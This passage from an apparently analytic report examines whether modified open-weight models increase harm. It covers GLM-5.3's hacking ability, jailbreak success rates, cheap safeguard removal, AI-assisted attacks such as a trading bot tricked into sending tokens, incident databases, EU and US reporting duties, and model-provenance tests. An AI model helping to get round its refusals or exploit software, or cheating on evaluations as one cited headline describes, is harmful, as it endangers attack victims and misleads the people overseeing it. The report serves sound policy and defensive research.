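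In a later essay, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because the companies' security teams will watch and block them. Saxe thinks open-weight models can be more useful to attackers once someone has removed the safety training and fine-tuned the model for attacks. In Anthropic's two cases, attackers used a closed model despite this risk, and Anthropic noticed them and banned their accounts.

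Saxe nevertheless doubts that AI has changed crime much so far. Tools for deceiving people with AI have been widely available for a few years, and attackers have not completely transformed their operations. A skilled and well-funded team could already break into any organisation. If Saxe is right, *f* (the fraction of harm that other tools would not have produced) is low for the best attackers, and any large increase in harm should come from less skilled ones. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). That is a prediction, not yet evidence of harm, and it comes from a company that sells protection against hackers.

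### The release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 a much more capable open-weight model became available to attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI, the upstream developer, had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had barely improved gpt-oss's hacking skill when they acted as a hostile downstream developer.

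According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.AI also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, so someone who downloads them can run the model without the screening or monitoring.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders since April because of its hacking ability. In one test, the models had to produce a complete exploit (a working attack) for a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. According to a summary by the blogger Jeroen Vonk, *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain the difference.

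A harder test required the models to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, while GLM-5.2, released only in June, succeeded in none. In a separate trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

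Other organisations also found the model unusually capable. In an assessment on 17 September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

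Irregular, an AI security research firm, gave the model 13 multi-stage attacks to carry out on simulated networks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Irregular found that code remembered from training had contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. Results on well-known software may therefore exaggerate how well the model would do on code it has never seen. However, memory cannot fully explain the discovery of previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's trial.

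### What modifying GLM-5.3 adds

A modified version was on sale by the end of August, and Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200.

An attacker may have little reason to modify a model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Even at 64 per cent, three independent attempts would all fail less than 5 per cent of the time. The official release that Irregular used refused none of the 13 tasks.

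If GLM-5.3 as released would have helped with an attack, *f* is close to zero for a version with its refusals removed that is used in the same attack. Removing the refusals may still save time, and it matters more for requests that the original model reliably refuses. A version fine-tuned to be better at hacking could also cause harm that the original would not have.

This limits what researchers can learn from GLM-5.3's release as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that lets them compare what happened before and after. A rise in attacks since August could show that releasing a capable open-weight model increased harm, but not that modifying the model did, unless investigators found that attackers had needed a modified version.

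A model with stronger refusals would be a better test, because attackers would have more reason to change its weights. GLM-5.2 may be such a model. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that includes CAISI, reports that it may be more resistant to prompts meant to bypass its safeguards than other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute because it competes with the makers of open-weight models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that capable open-weight alternatives undermine the business model of America's leading AI companies. The tests by CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute make it unlikely that Anthropic invented or greatly exaggerated GLM-5.3's abilities. Fasano and colleagues also report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models. This comparison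 deserves more caution because Anthropic chose the techniques and tested its own product. Anthropic's 2025 reports show that real attackers had got earlier Claude models to help them.

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can benefit too. Z.AI argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies. Both could be right, but neither argument shows whether attacks have increased.

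### The dispute over its effects

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in an article that the fears had been exaggerated. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview so alarming, but that more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public evidence that much had changed. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates the article to 6 October and reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. Lambert also argued that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, incidents would have increased but the world would have been more or less fine.

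Later that month, there was an unusual number of serious cyber incidents and newly discovered flaws, which some experts called "Black October". AI played a significant role in many of them, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce AI risks (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier article but admitted being "nervous about it". Lambert also conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works.

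Finding the most serious flaw of the month did not require a modified model, which shows how hard it is to blame open-weight models for the whole wave. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and it let an attacker take control of the computer running an unpatched site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. They planned to distribute a repair before announcing the flaw, but the secret came out more than six hours early. One software company had learned only that a PHP problem was coming, and found the flaw independently that night.

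At the end of the month, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator of new harm in any case, because hackers have robbed the industry for so long.

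Defenders were under strain. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and that the specialist firms Davison called for help had no capacity left. But *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders struggling with newly discovered flaws and false alarms as well as attacks, so their workload can grow faster than the number of victims. Even a clear rise in attacks would not show that GLM-5.3 was the cause, because closed models were also improving quickly.

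### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with Z.AI, and the victim rarely learns which model was involved. Running it privately requires powerful hardware. Even the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. At 4 bits per weight, they would take up about 160 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary laptop. An organised criminal group could rent or buy suitable machines, and a less skilled attacker could pay someone else for access.

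As of early October, no public reports had linked GLM-5.3, modified or not, to serious attacks, but this is only weak evidence that it had contributed to none. As a rough calculation, suppose it had contributed to 20 by then, and each had a 5 per cent chance of being publicly linked to the model. The chance of no public reports would be 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Someone who had originally considered 20 attacks and no attacks equally likely should still put the chance of 20 attacks at about 26 per cent.

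Attackers may also have needed more than a month. Lambert describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from people who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to set up such a site, get victims to visit it and use the stolen files. A better model may not speed up these steps as much as it speeds up finding the browser flaw.

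The lack of reports is better evidence against the most extreme warnings than against a rise in ordinary theft and extortion, which could have increased considerably without anyone connecting the increase to GLM-5.3. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. If a model of similar ability had soon crippled hospitals or power grids, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible.

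### Stronger originals make the same modification more dangerous

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

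AISI tested models in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that require an expert, and models had five attempts at each. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack by itself from beginning to end. One simulated a company with about 20 computers and required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

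The table also includes Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, with the time counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in early April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
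| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated company network | None given, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, browser exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | Nearly 5 months |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it used fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so finishing an attack on one does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

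AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched that jump on Anthropic's browser test within two months of the warning.

The narrowing gap makes the same modification more dangerous, because a modified model keeps the original's abilities. GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed would probably have failed the harder of Anthropic's tests, on which the original scored zero. The same change to GLM-5.3 produces a model that can sometimes take full control of a program. The formula's *h* (the average harm per use) can therefore rise sharply from one original model to the next even if the number of downstream developers stays the same.

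An increase in harm from modified models would not prove that the growing number of developers had caused it. To separate the effect of more developers from that of more capable models, researchers would have to compare modified versions of equally capable originals over time, or check whether the people responsible for the harm were new to modifying models.

The gap also determines how long defenders have to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can still exploit any of those flaws on unpatched computers.

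## Incident databases and legal reporting duties

Individual cases can show that modified models have harmed people, but showing whether such harm is becoming more common requires a record that collects cases in the same way every year. The two public records that come closest are the AI Incident Database, which human editors compile, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both show steep increases in cases, but they rarely show whether anyone had modified the model involved. Laws could require developers to report this, but existing duties fall mainly on upstream developers.

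### How cases enter the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and covers cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Editors check each submission against a minimum standard of AI involvement. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022. Checking by hand makes the records more reliable but is slow, and the database over-represents prominent cases and English-language media.

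The AI Incident Database describes its contents as "public incidents" and not as a record of everything that happens, because a case normally enters only if the press or researchers have covered it. The database can omit many cases. Twelve of the incidents added from May to July 2026 concerned fake sexual images, while Report Remove, the British service for children, received 420 reports of faked or altered images in the first half of the year. Entries also vary in scale, from a man accused of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography to a fake nude of one pupil in Texas.

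Incidents can enter the database long after the harm occurred. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. Of the first 122 incidents on the newer list, 119 have a date. Only 41 of these happened between May and July, and 47 happened before 2026. The total for 2025 will therefore keep growing as editors find older cases.

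Editors' interests also affect how many incidents a database records. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time, which produced a large group of incidents from one small country. Atherton warns against using such groups to measure how often harm occurred, since they partly reflect what the editors had time to research.

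### How the OECD's software finds cases

The OECD's monitor avoids the delay of human editing by relying on news articles and language models. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label. Another model then checks earlier entries for duplicates.

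This produces much larger numbers. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. The total of incidents and hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* was about 18,935 when the newest entries were from 10 November 2026, and about 19,565 when it listed entries from 2 December. That is an increase of 630 in 22 days, or about 29 a day.

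Many of these entries have little to do with the harms in the forecast. The hazards from early November include Norway's limits on new data centres, a warning about future job losses in Germany, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The software counted an airline's plan to outsource 850 jobs as an incident. It can also count one story more than once, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long court case could add several.

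### Missing information about the model

Even a reliable count of AI incidents could not test the forecast unless it recorded whether someone had modified the model. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out in full the OECD's standard form for reporting incidents. None of the form's 29 criteria covers modification.

Three optional criteria come close. They cover the system's name and version, its usage rights (with "open source" among the options), and how the model itself contributed. The seven mandatory criteria cover matters such as the severity and type of harm, so a report can be complete without naming the model. Another optional criterion covers which organisations "developed and/or deployed" the system. If the hospital supplier's summariser misstated a dose, the entry could list the upstream developer, the supplier, the hospital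 or all three, without showing who had changed what.

The AI Incident Database adds more detailed labels to some of its entries. The main labels in its *List of taxonomies* cover the sector, the basis on which harm was distributed, and the system's known goal, technology and technical failure. None of them covers modification. Experts often have to infer the technical causes, because outsiders seldom know them.

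The incidents' titles give a rough idea of what the sources contain. None of the first 122 on Atherton's list mentions a fine-tuned, modified or uncensored model. About 20 name a well-known model or chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. Most of the rest refer only to "AI-generated" or "deepfake" material, which could have come from almost any model. One title describes a user tricking a trading bot linked to Grok into transferring $200,000 in tokens. If someone other than Grok's developer built the bot, the incident counts as harm from a downstream developer under Williams and colleagues' broad definition. The database groups it with other incidents involving AI agents and cybersecurity.

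Longer descriptions can have the same gap. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025 in some detail. In one, Grok praised Hitler after its developer, xAI, relaxed the safety filters, so no downstream developer was responsible. The other two involved deepfake videos of a Chinese actor and fake copies of a bankrupt retailer's website, and the descriptions don't identify a model. A researcher counting modified models would have to investigate such cases from the beginning.

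### Why rising totals cannot confirm the forecast

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many harmful events occur and what share of them is recorded. Nobody knows what share the AI Incident Database captured in 2024 or 2025, but suppose 11,650 harmful events happened in 2024 and it captured 2 per cent of them, which gives its actual total of 233. If the number of events stayed the same in 2025 but the share captured rose to 3.1 per cent, the total would be about 361, almost exactly the number recorded.

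Press attention to AI has grown. The OECD notes that incidents seem to get more coverage but have become a smaller share of all AI news. The smaller share does not show that AI has become safer, since the volume of AI news also depends on product launches, share prices and elections. But a large part of the rise in the monitor's count could come from journalists writing more about AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore tracks the share of coverage for each theme, such as child safety or cyberattacks.

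Wider use also raises incident totals, and this increase reflects real harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) predicts more frequent and more severe incidents as models become more capable, more autonomous and more widely used. It also cites the theory that serious accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. These reasons apply to unmodified models too, so incidents would be expected to rise even if the number of downstream developers stopped growing.

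Changes in method make comparisons over time harder. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match. Until that work is finished, part of any difference between earlier and later years may come from the software. The AI Incident Database has kept its human editors, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written when the database had just over 750 incidents, describes recurring problems in classifying them. By July 2026 its incident numbers had passed 1,600. If editors cannot keep up, the totals will understate any increase in incidents.

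Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask organisations directly. In one that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Incidents may therefore have become more frequent at affected organisations without becoming more widespread. The survey left out China, and its figures cover all AI incidents, not only those involving modified models.

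### Who becomes a provider under European law

A legal duty to report could produce better evidence than news coverage does, if it applied to the people who modify models. The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, on the "provider", who is normally the upstream developer. The Act does not explain when a modification makes someone else a provider, so the European Commission published guidelines in 2025. Under these guidelines, a downstream developer becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, but it can also consider other evidence.

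Suppose the hospital supplier starts from a model with 70 billion weights, trained on about 7.1 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token, so the original took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The line for becoming a provider is a third of that:

3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 10^24

The supplier has 500 notes of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 3 million tokens:

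6 × 70 billion × 3 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^18

This is about one 800,000th of the threshold. The supplier would need about 1.2 billion notes to reach it in a single pass. Larger projects would usually fall short too, since even the training on cleaned science texts that Davidson and colleagues examined used only about 10 per cent as much compute as the original training. Merging and compressing models would hardly ever reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few downstream developers to be covered.

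Even if this supplier crossed the threshold, it would not have to report incidents. It would have to provide documentation about its modification, including a public summary of the training data. The Act requires only providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry that risk. If someone modifies such a model heavily enough to create a new one, the Commission presumes that the new model also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission. If the original model cost $300 million in computing, a modification would normally have to cost over $100 million to count as a new model.

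The guidelines do not specify whether a developer must add up several smaller modifications, though Orrick advises keeping track of them in case it must. A similar problem arises when different developers modify a model in turn. If seven of them each added training worth 5 per cent of the original, the final model would have had 35 per cent more training, but no single developer would have come near a third.

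It is also unclear who must document a modification below the threshold. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, but the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider anything. A company that licenses its model commercially can require reports in the contract. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has modified it, and it can lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models if its licence restricts users too much.

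Those who market a modified model under their own name or trademark may be an exception and could become the provider. Orrick suggests that licences should spell this out. Most derivatives on Hugging Face appear under the uploader's account name, so a broad reading could make a huge number of people providers. That would be hard to reconcile with the AI Office's expectation of very few.

### Computation as a measure of risk

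The one-third test can miss dangerous changes because they can be very cheap. Removing a large model's refusals can cost less than $200, and abliteration involves no training at all. Someone could therefore publish a leading open-weight model without its safeguards and remain far below the threshold. The test might also capture a university that spent heavily on teaching a model a neglected language.

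Williams and colleagues suggest that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. The one-third test avoids covering too many people but tracks risk poorly. They see some use for computation, because a very large amount may indicate that a developer has made a model much more capable. But they note that downstream developers may not know how much computation they have used, and suggest the amount of training data as an alternative.

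*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes a hybrid test that combines a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", which assesses whether the modification creates new risks or worsens existing ones. Such a test could cover someone who removed a model's refusals for $200, if a clear increase in risk were enough by itself to meet it. It would be less predictable than a computation threshold alone, since two assessors could disagree about the same model. People who remove safeguards on purpose are also unlikely to assess themselves honestly.

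Some of their other proposals would directly improve the evidence. They recommend testing the original and modified models together, which could show whether the modification caused a harmful answer or the original would have given it too. They also want a new database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Small firms would get simpler compliance rules but would remain liable for harm.

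### Three ways to regulate modification

Williams and colleagues compare three broad approaches, which governments could combine.

| Approach | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Require them to register, test modified models and report incidents | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous modification | The rules would cover many small and varied developers, which could stifle innovation and make enforcement difficult |
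| Regulate upstream developers | Require them to monitor or limit fine-tuning, vet customers and leave a safety margin | The rules stay focused on a few well-resourced companies | The regulator may be unable to act against the modifier, and many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models |
| Rely on liability law and guidance | Clarify when a modifier must pay for harm, and publish voluntary advice | The regulated group does not grow, and courts can deal with harms that nobody foresaw | Victims may struggle to prove fault and causation, and developers can ignore the advice |

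They recommend voluntary guidance as a minimum, including advice that downstream developers promptly report incidents involving their models. Any rules for upstream developers should also require them to consider how others might modify their models. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if harms persisted despite these measures.

Under this order, governments would wait for evidence of harm from modified models before regulating the people who make them, but much of that evidence may never appear without reporting duties. Williams and colleagues offer a partial solution, noting that light requirements such as registration could help regulators understand downstream developers before deciding on stricter rules. Registration would at least let regulators count the developers who comply.

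They also sketch a narrower rule for later use. It would apply to people who modify a regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reasons to believe they may have created an unacceptable risk. These people would have to register and then show that the risk is acceptable or that they have reduced it. Unlike the one-third test, this rule would cover anyone who removes a regulated model's safeguards and publishes the result, however little computation the change took.

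The hospital supplier would probably fall outside the rule if it weakened the model's refusals by accident, but it could fall within the rule if it tested the model and discovered the loss. A firm that wanted to avoid registering would then have a reason not to test, even though the experiments on accidental loss of safety are a reason to do so. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a basic test from everyone who modifies the most capable models, but that requirement would apply to many more developers.

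Lawsuits could produce evidence without a reporting system, because they force both sides to disclose what they know. Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so may have to pay for harm caused by defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there are no rulings under it yet. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would exclude many hobbyists from liability under it. Victims also have to learn that a modified model was involved before they can sue the person who modified it.

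### What small modifiers have to report

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model on an ordinary budget will almost never have to report an incident as a model provider. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include some medical ones, require serious incidents to be reported to national authorities regardless of how much computation was used. If the summariser counted as high-risk, the supplier would have to report a patient's serious injury, but because the report would focus on the product, it might not reveal that fine-tuning had caused the mistake. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the high-risk rules. The EU's 2026 ban on systems for making non-consensual intimate images also has no computation threshold, but it does not require reports about those systems.

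American state laws add few reporting duties for small developers that modify existing models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the threshold is about 33 times the computation used to train the hospital supplier's original model. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Colorado's 2024 law provided for reports of algorithmic discrimination, which is not among the harms in the forecast.

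In November 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that would require rapid incident reports, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD monitor. The announcement followed a breach of a health department website by an OpenAI agent. The reports would help to test the forecast of rising harms from modified models only if the duty covers downstream developers and the form includes a question about whether anyone had modified the model.

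Platforms have information that regulators lack, but their rules produce few incident reports. Hugging Face can link each derivative model to an account, but it relies largely on users to report harmful ones. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service know more about their customers' models, but OpenAI's withdrawal from that business will reduce the amount of information available from such companies.

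Regulators will learn most about the few companies that train or retrain very large models, and almost nothing directly about the thousands of people who make modified versions. Information about these people will have to come from lawsuits, outside researchers and prosecutions, such as those under Britain's new offence for image-abuse models.

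## Measurements that would show whether harm is rising

Williams and colleagues advised policymakers to monitor harms involving foundation models closely and to investigate whether modified versions had caused them. This would require a count of harms, the identity of the model involved in each, a measure of how much people use modified models, and an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had modified the model. Each type of harm needs its own count, since a single total could obscure a rise in one type if another fell.

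### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In the first year, investigators can identify the model in 20 per cent of cases, and they record 100 cases involving modified models. Two years later they can identify it in 40 per cent of cases, and they record 300. Recorded cases have tripled, but part of the increase comes from better tracing. Dividing each count by the fraction traced gives an estimate of the true number:

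100 ÷ 0.20 = 500

300 ÷ 0.40 = 750

| | First year | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases involving modified models | 100 | 300 | +200 per cent |
| Estimated cases | 500 | 750 | +50 per cent |
| Uses of modified models | 100 million | 200 million | +100 per cent |
| Estimated cases per million uses | 5 | 3.75 | −25 per cent |

These results support the forecast if it was about total harm, which fits its wording best, but they contradict a rise in harm per use. The table doesn't show whether modified models' share of all AI harm rose, because it omits the total number of cases caused by AI of every kind. If that total was 5,000 in the first year, modified models caused 10 per cent of cases. Their share then fell to 7.5 per cent if the total in the later year was 10,000, or rose to 12.5 per cent if it was 6,000.

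A modified model can also be involved in a case without making it any worse. Suppose the original model would have refused, and the offender had no other tool, in 60 per cent of the first year's 500 cases but only 40 per cent of the 750 later cases. Modification then made 300 cases worse in each period, so the harm attributable to it did not rise.

The estimate depends heavily on the tracing rate. If investigators had traced 60 per cent of the later cases, the number of cases would have stayed at 500. They may also find modified models harder to trace than commercial services, which keep records. If they traced 40 per cent of all the later cases but only 25 per cent of those involving modified models, the later estimate would be 1,200. An evaluator could measure these rates by giving investigators test cases made with known models, some modified, and counting how many they trace. Even with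 a perfect tracing rate, the estimate would leave out cases that nobody reports.

Use is just as uncertain. If harm had risen by 50 per cent, harm per use would have halved if use had tripled, but would not have changed if use had also risen by 50 per cent. Hugging Face has download logs, and companies that run open-weight models for customers can count requests, but nobody can observe use on private computers. If people moved from their own machines to hosted services, measured use would rise even if actual use did not.

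### Identifying a model's ancestors from its weights

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research showing that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Investigators who have such a model's file can still look for its parent by comparing its weights with those of possible parents. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative still closely matches its parent, while models trained separately have unrelated weights.

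Bin Adil and Aamir's software checks whether one model was derived from another by comparing samples from the same positions in both. For a 15-gigabyte model, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes. On one of its measures, where 1 means a perfect match, a compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test with 13 derivatives and eight possible parents, the software identified the right parent every time, and it produced no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

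The software can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged if the analyst supplies the right list of candidates. One developer had combined three models at 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and the software estimated 37, 35 and 29 per cent.

Thirteen derivatives are too few to show how often the software would fail across Hugging Face. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing its behaviour, which defeats three of the four signals the software uses. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that such rearrangement does not affect. The test correctly separated three descendants of Llama 2 from seven models with the same design that were trained separately.

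The weight-comparison test works only if both models have the same number and width of layers. It can show that two models are related but not which came first, though upload dates could often settle the order. No test of weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, because the two models share no weights.

### Identifying a model's ancestors from its behaviour

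Investigators can rarely get the weights behind a criminal chatbot or a "nudify" app, but they can often send it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model derives from another by using 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model reliably gets wrong in an unusual way. A derivative tends to repeat the same mistakes. When set to falsely match 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the test recognised 87.8 per cent of related pairs, compared with 19.4 per cent for the best of four earlier methods.

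Even a 1 per cent false-match rate matters when few of the tested models are related to the suspected parent. Suppose investigators test 1,000 services, of which 50 run descendants of that parent. They would expect about 44 correct matches and 10 false ones, so nearly one match in five would be wrong. If only five services ran descendants, false matches would outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. An analyst who wants only the total can subtract the expected number of false matches, but that doesn't help a wrongly accused developer. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their test as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. They also did not test it against developers who try to evade it.

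Comparing a model with more possible parents raises the chance of a false match. With 50 unrelated candidates and an independent 1 per cent error rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing all the candidates together. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both 96 per cent of the time and named 2.1 models on average. It was tested only on models with up to 3 billion weights, far smaller than the models that most worry security experts.

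Good results on familiar models may not carry over to new ones. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried a less demanding test, which compares how many tokens two services report for the same texts. The test classified all 12 pairs of models correctly during development. Only six of 12 new pairs returned enough data for a result, and the test recognised just two of the four related pairs among those six. Chen recorded the other six pairs as uninformative rather than unrelated. Estimates of a tracing rate should do the same, because counting uninformative results as evidence that a model is unmodified would make modified models look rarer than they are.

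These tests identify a model's family, which includes both the original and its derivatives, so investigators also need to compare the model with the original to show that someone modified it. This is fairly simple if they have the weights, although compression changes them too. Without the weights, they need a second kind of test. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, which each model gets right or wrong in its own stable pattern. A service whose model shares GLM-5.3's ancestry but does not match its answers is probably running a modified version, though nobody seems to have tried the two kinds of test together.

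### Working from an image or a conversation

Often the only evidence is the harmful output itself. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small network to recognise faint patterns that each image generator leaves in its pictures. The network correctly identified the generator for 98.9 per cent of images from one set of 25 generators and 95 per cent from another set of 27. Another version still worked well on compressed, blurred or cropped images.

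The network often attributed images from fine-tuned models it had not seen in training to related models it had seen, and did so with high confidence. This is its main weakness, and a serious one for testing the forecast, because an investigator could trace a picture to Stable Diffusion and miss the adapter that made it possible to depict the victim. Forensic laboratories could reduce the problem by adding modified models to the network's list as they find them. In one experiment, the network learned ten new generators this way and recognised their images 85 per cent of the time.

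*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a method that identified the model behind a text conversation with 98 per cent accuracy. The method was tested on only six candidate models, all as originally released, so the result does not show that it could recognise a modified version.

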